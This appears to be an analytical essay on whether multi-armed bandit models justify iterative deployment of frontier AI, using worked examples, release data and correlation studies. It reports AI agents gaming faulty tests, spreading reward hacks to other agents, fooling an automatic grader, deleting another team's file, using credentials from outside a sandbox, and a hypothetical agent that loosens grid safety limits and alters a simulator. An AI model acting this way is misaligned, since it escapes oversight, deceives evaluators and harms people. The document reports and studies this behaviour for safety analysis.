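# Do bandit models fit the deployment of frontier AI systems?

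## What a bandit model assumes, and the argument it offers for deploying AI

A bandit problem is a problem of repeated choice in which people learn what an option is worth only by taking it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds has to decide which to play, how often, and when to move on. A doctor choosing between two treatments for a disease can face the same problem. Suppose the old treatment cures half the patients, while only three patients have ever taken the new one, and one of them recovered. On that evidence, the old treatment is the better choice for the next patient. But if every doctor reasons this way, no fourth patient ever takes the new treatment, and if it would have cured 80% of patients, fewer people recover than could have.

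Allied scientists struggled with the bandit problem during the Second World War, and the statistician Herbert Robbins gave it its modern form in 1952. Its best-known lesson is that an uncertain option can be worth trying even when the first try has a negative expected payoff, because the chooser can use what they learn many times over. AI developers face a choice that looks similar. Nobody knows everything a new system will do until people use it, and the developer can either hold it back or release it and find out. (Release here means making a new or updated system available for use, inside or outside the company.) Whether the lesson applies to frontier AI systems, the most capable ones of their time, depends on what the bandit model assumes.

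In a bandit model, each option is an *arm*, and each use of an arm is a *pull*. A pull yields a *payoff*, which can be negative, and some information about the arm. The chooser sees only the outcome of that arm, so a doctor never finds out how the same patient would have done on another treatment. Theorists call this *bandit feedback*. The *safe option* is a choice with a known payoff, which for AI release means not deploying the new system. *Exploration* is choosing an arm partly to learn from its outcome. *Exploitation* is choosing whichever arm already looks best. *Regret* is the total payoff lost by not always making the best choice. If one treatment cures 80% of patients and another cures 50%, a doctor who gives the second to 20 patients has an expected regret of six cures.

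The last term is the *discount factor*, the weight between 0 and 1 that the chooser gives to the next period relative to this one. At a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes next period and 0.81 the period after, and a payoff of 1 every period, starting now and continuing forever, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A more patient chooser has a higher discount factor and more reason to explore, because exploring gives up some payoff now for benefits that mostly come later.

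### Why a losing first try can pay

In a simple example, a new AI system has a 0.6 chance of being bad and is otherwise good. A good system gains 1 per period and a bad one loses 1. One period of use reveals which it is, and the developer then withdraws a bad system and returns to the safe option, which yields 0. There are 10 periods.

The first period alone has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, so a developer who planned only one period ahead would refuse to try the system. Over all ten periods, trying it has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, because the developer gains 1 in every period if the system is good, but loses 1 only in the first period if it is bad, and then stops using it.

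Trying the system is worthwhile only because the developer can stop. If the developer had to commit to all ten periods, the system would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. The option to withdraw is therefore worth 5.4, the 0.6 chance of a bad system times the nine periods of harm that withdrawal avoids. Trying also has the lower expected regret, 0.6 compared with 4 for never trying, since never trying gives up a system worth 10 four times in ten.

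In general, let p be the chance that the system is bad, g the gain per period from a good one, N the number of periods and c the one-off loss from a bad one. Trying is worth (1 − p)gN − pc, which is positive when

p < gN / (gN + c).

In the example the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, so the developer should try a system even if it has a 90% chance of being bad. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss from a bad trial is 10 instead of 1, the threshold drops to one half, and if the loss is 100, it drops to about 0.09. A loss that also ends all later choices needs a different calculation.

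With many uncertain arms, planning for every possible sequence of pulls soon becomes unmanageable. The British mathematician John Gittins showed in the 1970s that if the arms are independent and an arm doesn't change while nobody pulls it, the best possible policy is to score each arm separately and always pull the one with the highest score. An arm's score, now known as its *Gittins index*, is the payoff per period that a safe option would have to offer to make the chooser indifferent between taking it for good and trying the arm at least once, with freedom to switch afterwards. It equals the highest ratio of expected discounted payoff to expected discounted time on the arm that any stopping rule can achieve. If the example runs over an endless horizon with a discount factor of 0.9, the expected payoff is again 3.4, the expected time is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, and the index is about 0.74.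 The system is therefore worth trying when the safe option pays less than 0.74 per period, even though the system's expected payoff in the first period is −0.2.

A second approach, *optimism under uncertainty*, needs no prior probabilities. The chooser treats each arm as if it were about as good as the evidence still allows. In the version that Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published in 2002, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each arm's score, its *upper confidence bound*, is its average payoff so far plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds and n is the number of times the chooser has pulled that arm. Suppose that after 100 rounds one arm has averaged 0.6 over 90 pulls and another has averaged 0.5 over 10. Their scores are about 0.92 and 1.46, so the chooser pulls the second arm next, despite its lower average, because so little is known about it. Under this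 rule, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Optimism about a barely tested arm does little harm here because payoffs are restricted to between 0 and 1, so no single pull can lose more than 1.

### The assumptions behind the result

The figure of 3.4 rests on eight assumptions, several of them easy to overlook in so small an example.

1. A fixed menu of repeatable arms. No new options appear, and the chooser can return to the same arm at will. The system that pays in period ten is the very one that went on trial in period one.
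2. Stationary payoffs. An arm's payoff distribution does not change over time, so a system that is good at first stays good. Otherwise nobody could multiply g by N.
3. Prompt feedback. One period shows, without error, whether the system is bad. Every period of delay adds another loss before withdrawal.
4. Independent arms. Pulling one arm teaches nothing about the others and does not alter them.
5. Bounded losses. The cost c has a limit, and the limit is low enough for later gains to outweigh it.
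6. No lasting effects. Withdrawal puts the world back as it was, with the safe option still paying 0 and every other choice still open. An *absorbing catastrophe*, an outcome after which no further choices or recoveries are possible, would break this assumption in the worst way.
7. Information only from pulls. Tests, research and the passage of time reveal nothing, so a chooser who declines to try stays ignorant for good.
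8. One decision-maker. The same party makes the choice, sees the outcome, collects the gains and bears the losses.

Mathematicians have relaxed most of these assumptions in one variant or another. In "restless" bandits, arms change even while nobody pulls them, and other models allow late payoffs or a growing set of arms. Bandit reasoning can therefore still be useful when an assumption fails, but the threshold above no longer applies as it stands, and someone has to work out which way the answer changes.

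### How developers release a frontier system in 2026

The example has one trial and one verdict, but OpenAI's release of its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 had many more steps, and the first checks came during training. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had earlier compromised a third party's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and delayed a large training run for future versions until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

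Internal use came next, and it was already a kind of deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the launch, describes alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent. Monitors watched for misaligned behaviour and paged people who could stop the work. Meanwhile, OpenAI concluded from benchmarks and expert assessments that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. OpenAI delayed parts of the release while it strengthened the safeguards.

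Access then widened in steps. OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations on the first day, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers. Anthropic has taken similar steps more slowly. It initially let only a handful of organisations use its Mythos model because it considered existing safeguards insufficient, and released a safeguarded public version, Fable 5, less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By September the split had become routine, with Fable 5.1 open to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

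Bandit reasoning explains well why anyone would stage access like this. Suppose the developer in the example runs the first period at a tenth of full scale, so that gains and losses both shrink to a tenth, but the small trial is just as revealing. Trying is then worth 0.4 × (0.1 + 9) − 0.6 × 0.1 = 3.58 instead of 3.4. Whenever the first period has a negative expected payoff, a smaller first period is better. This argument depends on the small trial being as informative as the large one, and a harm that appears only when millions of people use a system, or when a few malicious people do, will not show up among a hundred trusted testers.

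After launch, OpenAI's classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions and can automatically stop unauthorised activity. OpenAI also keeps updating models after release. Its *Deployment safety* page lists October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out on 22 September.

The example depends most on withdrawal, which does happen. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks after limited use exposed failures that its existing tests had missed. The company turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In September it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests found problems with safety, alignment and task authorisation, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra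 Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In both cases OpenAI stopped a system before the public had it, which is much easier than recalling one that companies have already built into their work.

The developer also does not always decide alone whether to release a model. In Platformer's column on the launch of GPT-5.6, *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, the writer joked that the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it.

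Developers release new models quickly. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts 8 flagship releases from seven leading developers in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, counts 14 flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI between the start of the year and 22 September, one every 19 days, and at least 28 more from ten Chinese developers. The counts depend on what one calls a flagship, but OpenAI's documents show the same pace. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, is dated 11 December 2025, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November 2026, 75 days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Customers switch models almost as quickly. Cawley's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026), which uses data from the web-hosting company Vercel,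 reports that models had a half-life of six weeks and that most AI traffic ran on models less than two months old.

Turnover this fast lowers N. If a period in the example is a month and a successor replaces the system after two months, then N is 2, the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.67, and the value of the trial falls from 3.4 to 0.2.

### The case for deploying in order to learn

OpenAI calls its policy of learning through release *iterative deployment*. In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company argued for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at cognitive tasks in general. It wrote that a tight loop of release and correction would let people work out what they want while the stakes are still relatively low.

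OpenAI explained its reasons more fully in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025. The company had once pictured AGI as a sudden leap. If that were right, people could learn little about AGI from today's systems, and it would make sense to treat those systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. This is why OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The argument for deployment therefore depends on whether progress is continuous. OpenAI observed that whether people saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety or a chance to learn depended on which kind of progress they expected.

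Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the policy in April in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He wrote that society needs to contend with each new level of AI capability, understand it and integrate it, and that this takes time. He called the old worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

OpenAI does not put its case in terms of arms and pulls. Put in those terms, the argument runs roughly as follows:

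1. Before release, nobody can know for certain whether a new AI system will do more good than harm.
2. Use in the world reveals harms that theory and testing miss.
3. If the system turns out to be harmful, its developer can withdraw or repair it before the losses grow large.
4. If it turns out to be beneficial, the gains continue for many periods, and the experience also helps to make later systems safe.
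5. The chance that the system is harmful is below the level at which the expected loss from a trial outweighs the expected gains.
6. Therefore society should deploy the system and learn from it, even if the first period of use has a negative expected payoff.

OpenAI accepts that prediction has limits and that deployment reveals what tests miss, and its July episode is evidence for both. The episode is also evidence that a developer can stop in time, though only in a small, closely watched trial among its own staff. In these statements, OpenAI gives no figures for how likely harm is or how large it might be, but it does allow for cases in which the argument fails. In the 2025 post, it foresees models whose risks are unacceptable even relative to their benefits, and suggests testing those in secure settings, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI has developed instead of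 the AI itself. Altman wrote that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that there may be periods when developers and governments must solve serious safety problems before going further. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI limited its call for AI to "diffuse everywhere" to systems at around today's capability levels, and treated superintelligence separately.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks the company puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. He reads the post as subtly favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The threshold formula shows how such a presumption can arise without recklessness. With ten periods and equal stakes, the formula favours release until the chance of a bad system passes 91%. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to dispute the stakes, the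 number of periods, or one of the assumptions behind the calculation.

Part of OpenAI's case lies outside the basic bandit model. Giving society time to adapt is a reason to release early that doesn't depend on learning an arm's reward. Early release changes the world in which the next system arrives, whereas pulling an arm in a bandit problem changes only what the chooser knows. The hope that one system's release will make the next one safer also departs from the model, because pulling one independent arm gives no information about the others. This departure favours deployment, which matters because current turnover makes N small. A system that stays in use for two months has little time to make up for any losses from trying it, so much of the benefit has to come from what developers learn about its successors. OpenAI's 2025 post describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not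 definitive" for future ones.

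## Fixed, independent arms: what past systems reveal about the next one

In a clinical trial, a hundred patients take the same drug, so every result is evidence about that drug. When an AI developer releases ten systems in a year, each system is different, and some are widely used for only a few weeks. Those releases might amount to ten pulls of one arm or to one pull each of ten arms, and how much anyone can infer from them about the eleventh system depends on which it is.

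### What counts as an arm

The most literal approach treats each model as an arm. A trained model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay the same until the developer changes them. People may use a popular model many millions of times, which gives plenty of pulls of a fairly fixed arm, even if its effects on the world can change after release. But if models have a half-life of six weeks, as in the Vercel data, the arm soon stops being an option, and knowledge of it is of little use unless it carries over to the replacement.

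A developer's training method lasts longer than any one model. If the arm is the combination of data, training procedures and safety checks that a company applies to each model, every release is another pull of the same arm. But this holds only while the method stays the same, and developers keep changing it, partly because of what they learn from each release. When OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new tests in July, it improved its method but also made its earlier releases a less exact guide to later ones.

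The arm could also be the policy of releasing the next, stronger system once it passes the current checks. Society can follow this policy for as long as there are stronger systems to release, and arguments for iterative deployment really defend this policy. But each pull releases a more capable system than the last, so the possible gains and losses keep growing. If the policy has gone well 20 times, all 20 results come from weaker systems than the next one.

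The choice of arm greatly affects which failure rates a clean record can rule out. Suppose a developer has released 12 models, people have used each a million times, and nothing has gone seriously wrong. If the arm is the latest model and its uses are independent, its failure rate is probably below 3 in a million per use, because a higher rate would produce a million clean uses less than one time in twenty. If the arm is the method, there have been 12 pulls, and the same standard rules out only failure rates above 22% per release. Under the policy reading there are also 12 pulls, but they don't share a single failure rate to estimate.

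### Bandits whose menus change

*Arm-Acquiring Bandits* (Whittle, 1981) proves that the Gittins index remains the optimal way to divide effort between projects when new ones keep appearing. The proof assumes that the chooser knows what kind of project each new one is and how projects of that kind tend to develop, and that new arrivals don't depend on which projects the chooser worked on before. Frontier AI violates the last condition because developers use the revenue and experience from one model to build the next. No one has statistics on how systems develop at a level of capability that no system has reached, either.

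Other models make the supply of arms unlimited. Berry and colleagues formalised this version in 1997, according to *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015). Each new arm's average payoff is drawn at random from one fixed distribution, which theorists call the *reservoir*. The chooser has to try enough arms to find a good one, and pull each arm enough times to tell whether it is good. *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* (2018) reports that Berry and colleagues focused on arms that either succeed or fail, with success rates spread evenly over a known range.

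If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chooser has to try about 1/ε arms to find one that fails only a fraction ε of the time. Dropping each bad arm at its first failure means the search produces about 1/ε failures, and staying with the good arm for n pulls adds about εn more. The total, 1/ε + εn, is smallest when ε = 1/√n, where it equals 2√n. With 10,000 pulls, the chooser tries about 100 arms, settles on one that fails 1% of the time, and has about 200 failures in all. This is a good result only if each bad arm causes just one failure, that failure is tolerable, and the hundredth arm comes from the same reservoir as the first.

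Arms can also disappear. *Mortal Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chakrabarti, Kumar and colleagues, 2008) was motivated by online advertisements, which come and go as campaigns end and budgets run out. In one version of its model, each arm has the same chance of dying in every period, whether or not anyone pulls it, and a new arm replaces each one that dies. Average regret per pull falls towards zero in an ordinary bandit problem as the chooser learns, but it does not in this one, because the chooser has to keep exploring new arms.

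If a single pull reveals an arm's payoff, the best rule is to keep any arm whose payoff is above a threshold until it dies and to discard the rest at once. When payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and arms live for L periods on average, the threshold is √L / (√L + 1). An arm's payoff must therefore be at least 0.91 to be worth keeping if arms live for 100 periods on average, but only 0.67 if they live for four. The optimistic rule from 2002, which tries every arm repeatedly before relying on its average payoff, also does badly when arms have short lives. In simulations with 1,000 arms, Chakrabarti and colleagues found that this rule spent almost all its time exploring and had a regret of nearly 0.5 per turn, about the same as choosing at random.

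*Reducing Exploration of Dying Arms in Mortal Bandits* adds the refinement that a chooser shouldn't explore arms that are about to disappear. This is right for advertisements, because what one learns about an advertisement is useless once it is gone, but it could be wrong for AI models, because studying a model in its last weeks may help with the next one.

None of these models allows that kind of carry-over, because their arms are independent. The mortal-bandit analysis even assumes that the chooser knows the distribution from which new arms come, so the chooser can learn nothing about arm 21 from the first 20. With frontier AI, that distribution is in dispute.

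### Correlation speeds up learning and weakens a clean record

Suppose the ten periods of the earlier example contain five successive systems, each lasting two periods with a 0.6 chance of being bad. If the systems are independent, each trial is worth only 0.2, as before, and the five together are worth 1. Now suppose all five come from one training method that produces either only good systems or only bad ones. One trial then shows whether all five are good or bad, and trying is worth 3.4, the same as for a single system that lasted ten periods.

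Correlation between systems can even reverse the decision whether to try one. Suppose each system lasts two periods and has a 0.75 chance of being bad. If the systems are independent, trying one is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 = −0.25, so nobody should try it. If all five are good or all five are bad, the first trial is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 = 1.75. Fast turnover therefore weakens the bandit argument much less when successive systems resemble each other.

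But the same resemblance raises the chance that all five systems are bad from 0.6⁵, about 8%, to 60%. This does little harm if the developer tries one system at a time and stops after the first failure, but much more if several systems are in use at once. A hospital that keeps a second company's model as a backup gains nothing from it if both models fail on the same day for the same reason.

Correlation also makes a good record less reassuring. Suppose 20 releases have gone by without a serious failure. If the releases are independent and each has the same chance q of failing, the chance of such a record is (1 − q)²⁰, which drops below 5% once q exceeds about 14%. At 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is below about 14%. If the releases are correlated, they carry less information than their number suggests. The average of n results with a correlation of r between each pair is about as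 precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent results. With n = 20 and r = 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about 1.9 effective trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 14% to about 79%. More releases would hardly help. At this correlation the number of effective trials never reaches 2, however many systems come out, and the limit never falls below about 78%.

The formula is a heuristic because it describes the precision of an average, while the chance of seeing no failures depends on how failures cluster, which a single correlation doesn't determine. Suppose that half the time all 20 releases succeed or all fail, and otherwise they are independent. The correlation is then 0.5, and 20 clean releases are compatible with a failure rate of up to 90%. If instead the failure rate varies between batches of systems according to a beta distribution, a standard choice for an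 unknown probability, the same correlation gives a limit of about 67%. Nobody has measured the correlation between serious failures of frontier releases, so 0.5 is only an illustration. A person with good independent reasons to expect safe systems shouldn't start believing in a failure rate of 79%, since the calculation shows only how little the record can add to those reasons.

### How alike AI systems are

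*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured correlation in a milder kind of failure, wrong answers, across 71 language models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement probably comes from the questions. But models agreed more when they shared a company or an architecture, and more accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for both. If that pattern continues, systems will become less independent as they improve.

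Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have suited the job less well, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has a poor chance at the other 19 firms.

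Newer measurements of the correlation between models vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, consulting all three models gives about as much information as consulting 1.2 independent ones. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 tasks of a different kind, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while eight other models formed a cluster with an average correlation of 0.90. Whether two developers' systems fail together can therefore depend on the kind of work.

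Average correlations can also understate the risk of every model failing at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found an average pairwise correlation of 0.46 among 15 frontier models on one set of questions. A standard statistical model with that correlation predicts that all 15 will be wrong on 0.11% of questions, but they were all wrong on 3.3%, 30 times as many. The gap remained with only one model from each developer. On a harder set the ratio was about six, though that result rests on only six questions that every model got wrong.

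Picking models whose answers look different does not reliably prevent them from failing together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that correlated failure was 48% lower among the fifth of model pairs that differed most in how they seemed to produce their answers than among the fifth that differed least. When pairs were equally different on that measure, those whose answers were further apart in meaning failed together as often as those whose answers were closer.

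These figures all concern exam questions, forecasts and similar tasks. Cheating is closer to the behaviour that worries people about advanced systems, and the UK AI Security Institute found it in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Cheating can also make test results misleading, since a model that exploits a flaw in a test may seem to have an ability it lacks.

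Cheating can also spread from one AI agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams where agents could read each other's earlier submissions, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

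The model's weights were identical in every case, but a long, clean record of the model working alone would have been a very poor guide to how it behaves in a team. Even for a lone agent, one added sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68. On this evidence, the arm has to include the instructions, the tools and the other agents around the model, as well as its weights.

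Vaid then put a single cheater into networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. No submission carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. Treating those agents as 256 independent trials would be a serious mistake. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, and warnings from honest agents held cheating on the first problem at 12%. In a separate experiment, seeing an accepted cheat made agents far more likely to cheat on their next problem in the same conversation, but the effect nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Cheating seems to spread mainly through what agents can currently see, which a developer can control.

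Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Google DeepMind saw a cheat spread without planting one. It set 100 agents to work on 71 open problems, and they had correctly solved 37 when one discovered a way to fool the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the trick had spread through the agents' shared library and the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

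Models also differ a great deal. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues, in a different setting, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one of them, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

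| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates, which somewhat supports treating a developer's method as the arm. Google's results count against this, since its rates range from 8% to 63% and the reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon are dated only six days apart.

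Versions of a single model can differ just as much. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had tested two versions of Claude Mythos in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Using the first rate to predict the second would have given an estimate more than twelve times too high, and the next such estimate could be too low by as much.

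### When competence is the danger

Danger may come from capability itself, which is a deeper problem for the policy reading than noisy evidence. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system is disastrous even though a weaker system with the same goal is harmless or useful. In their model, a designer cares about outcomes but can't write down everything that matters, so the agent pursues a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for what the designer wants. The agent understands its environment and chooses the course of action that scores highest on the proxy.

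Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world is useless but safe, like a robot with an untrained neural network that just falls over. An agent that knows the world well but pursues an arbitrary goal is much worse, because it can rearrange things on a large scale and most arrangements are bad for people. They define a catastrophe as performance below a threshold somewhere between the performance of these two agents.

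Their main theorem puts a minimum on how much information about the designer's wishes the proxy must contain for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/a) × D(v, ε).

Here a is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried. The threshold is v, and ε is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal competently. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as ε shrinks. The factor 1/a appears because any one good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

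How worrying the bound is depends on the numbers. With v = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and a = one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which a developer can easily supply. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger quantities. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole future history of requests, data and logs. They suggest that describing one might take terabytes, and that the list of alternatives might have millions or billions of entries. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

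The proof also assumes that the designer fixes the goal in advance and that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others, though a second theorem relaxes the latter assumption by grouping similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers usually train a system, freeze it and then deploy it, so it is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it. They leave open the question of when frozen systems are safe. The theorem therefore shows how a good record could fail to carry over to more capable systems, but not that the next release will be dangerous. In their example, a coding agent manages the software of an electricity grid and tries to reduce outages. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted, while a very competent one might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that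 would have exposed the risk.

A further result, which they call Goldilocks' law, is that an agent with suitably limited capability can be more useful than no agent, even if its proxy is crude. Together, the results describe a payoff that rises with capability and then falls. For example, suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions and, following the paper's formula, chooses each with probability proportional to e raised to the power of λ times its proxy score. The number λ is the *optimisation pressure*, a rough stand-in for capability. 500 of the actions do nothing and score 0 on the proxy, while 499 do the job, score 1 and have a true value of 1. The last action exploits the proxy, scoring 2, but does damage, with a true value of −10.

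| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Chance of the harmful action | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 9.7% | −0.08 |
| 5 | 22.8% | −1.51 |
| 6 | 44.6% | −3.91 |

Someone who has seen systems at pressures of 0, 1 and 2 has seen steady improvement. Even at 2, there is a 77% chance that 20 uses will pass without the harmful action. That person would have little reason to expect that a jump from 2 to 6 would be a disaster.

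### Whether gradual progress keeps past systems informative

One reply is that developers can go from 2 to 6 in small steps, so that each system is close to the one before it and should behave similarly. OpenAI's argument for learning from current systems relies on this kind of continuity. Chakrabarti and colleagues mention bandit models with a similar assumption, in which arms lie along a line and nearby arms have similar payoffs. Suppose evidence puts the current system's harm rate below 2%, and one step of capability can add at most one percentage point. The next system's rate is then below 3%, even before anyone tries it. Ten such steps without new evidence would raise the limit to 12%, but new evidence at each step can lower it.

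The example above also supports this reply. The chance of harm rises smoothly with the pressure, and each increase of 0.1 raises the odds of the harmful action relative to a useful one by only about 11%. A developer who measured true value after every small increase would see it level off just below a pressure of 2 and could stop there. I find nothing in the proofs of Marklund and colleagues that rules this out, since they compare capable agents with weak ones and do not study a developer who raises the pressure gradually while measuring true value.

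However, the reply holds only if the developer observes enough use at each step. At a pressure of 2, it takes about 230 independent uses to have a 95% chance of seeing the harmful action at least once, and correlated uses would reveal less. Each step also has to be a small change in behaviour, not just in version number. The change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, and the gap between two Gemini 4 models, suggest that version numbers are a poor measure of how much behaviour differs.

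Finally, weaker systems must be able to take the harmful action. In the example they always can, with a small probability that grows. In reality, an agent that can't alter a simulator will never be seen altering one, so the observed harm rate can stay at zero until a slightly better agent succeeds. Weaker systems may still try and fail, and their failed attempts are valuable evidence if somebody is looking for them. But they may also never try, and then even the closest predecessors of the system that succeeds would have given no warning.

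## Stationary payoffs and prompt feedback: harms that change, build up or arrive late

Even if a developer never replaced a system, the system's record could go out of date. The basic bandit model rules this out by assuming that payoffs are *stationary*, which means that individual payoffs may vary a lot but their probabilities stay the same. The average of past payoffs is therefore a good guide to future ones. For example, a coin that has landed heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses will probably keep landing heads about 70% of the time, as long as its shape doesn't change.

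Suppose a system's payoff is 1 in its first period of use and falls by 0.2 each period. The system breaks even in the sixth period and does harm from the seventh. A developer who keeps it until its average payoff falls to zero will withdraw it after the eleventh period, when losses of 3 have cancelled the gains of 3.

The developer could look only at recent outcomes, but a handful of outcomes is a noisy guide. If outcomes vary by about σ around a mean that drifts by δ per period, the average of the last w outcomes predicts the next one's mean with a squared error of roughly

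σ²/w + δ²w²/4.

The first term is the error from noise, which shrinks as w grows, and the second is the error from stale data, which grows. Their sum is smallest when w is the cube root of 2σ²/δ². With σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 27, so someone with 10,000 outcomes would predict better using only the last 27 than all of them. If the drift is ten times as fast, the best window shrinks to about six outcomes and the typical error more than doubles.

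Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, adapt the optimistic rule of 2002 to changing payoffs by restarting it at intervals, using a sliding window of recent outcomes, or giving older outcomes less weight. They prove that, for a given limit on how much payoffs can change, the worst-case regret of each version is within a constant factor of the lowest any rule can achieve.

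### Same weights, different payoffs

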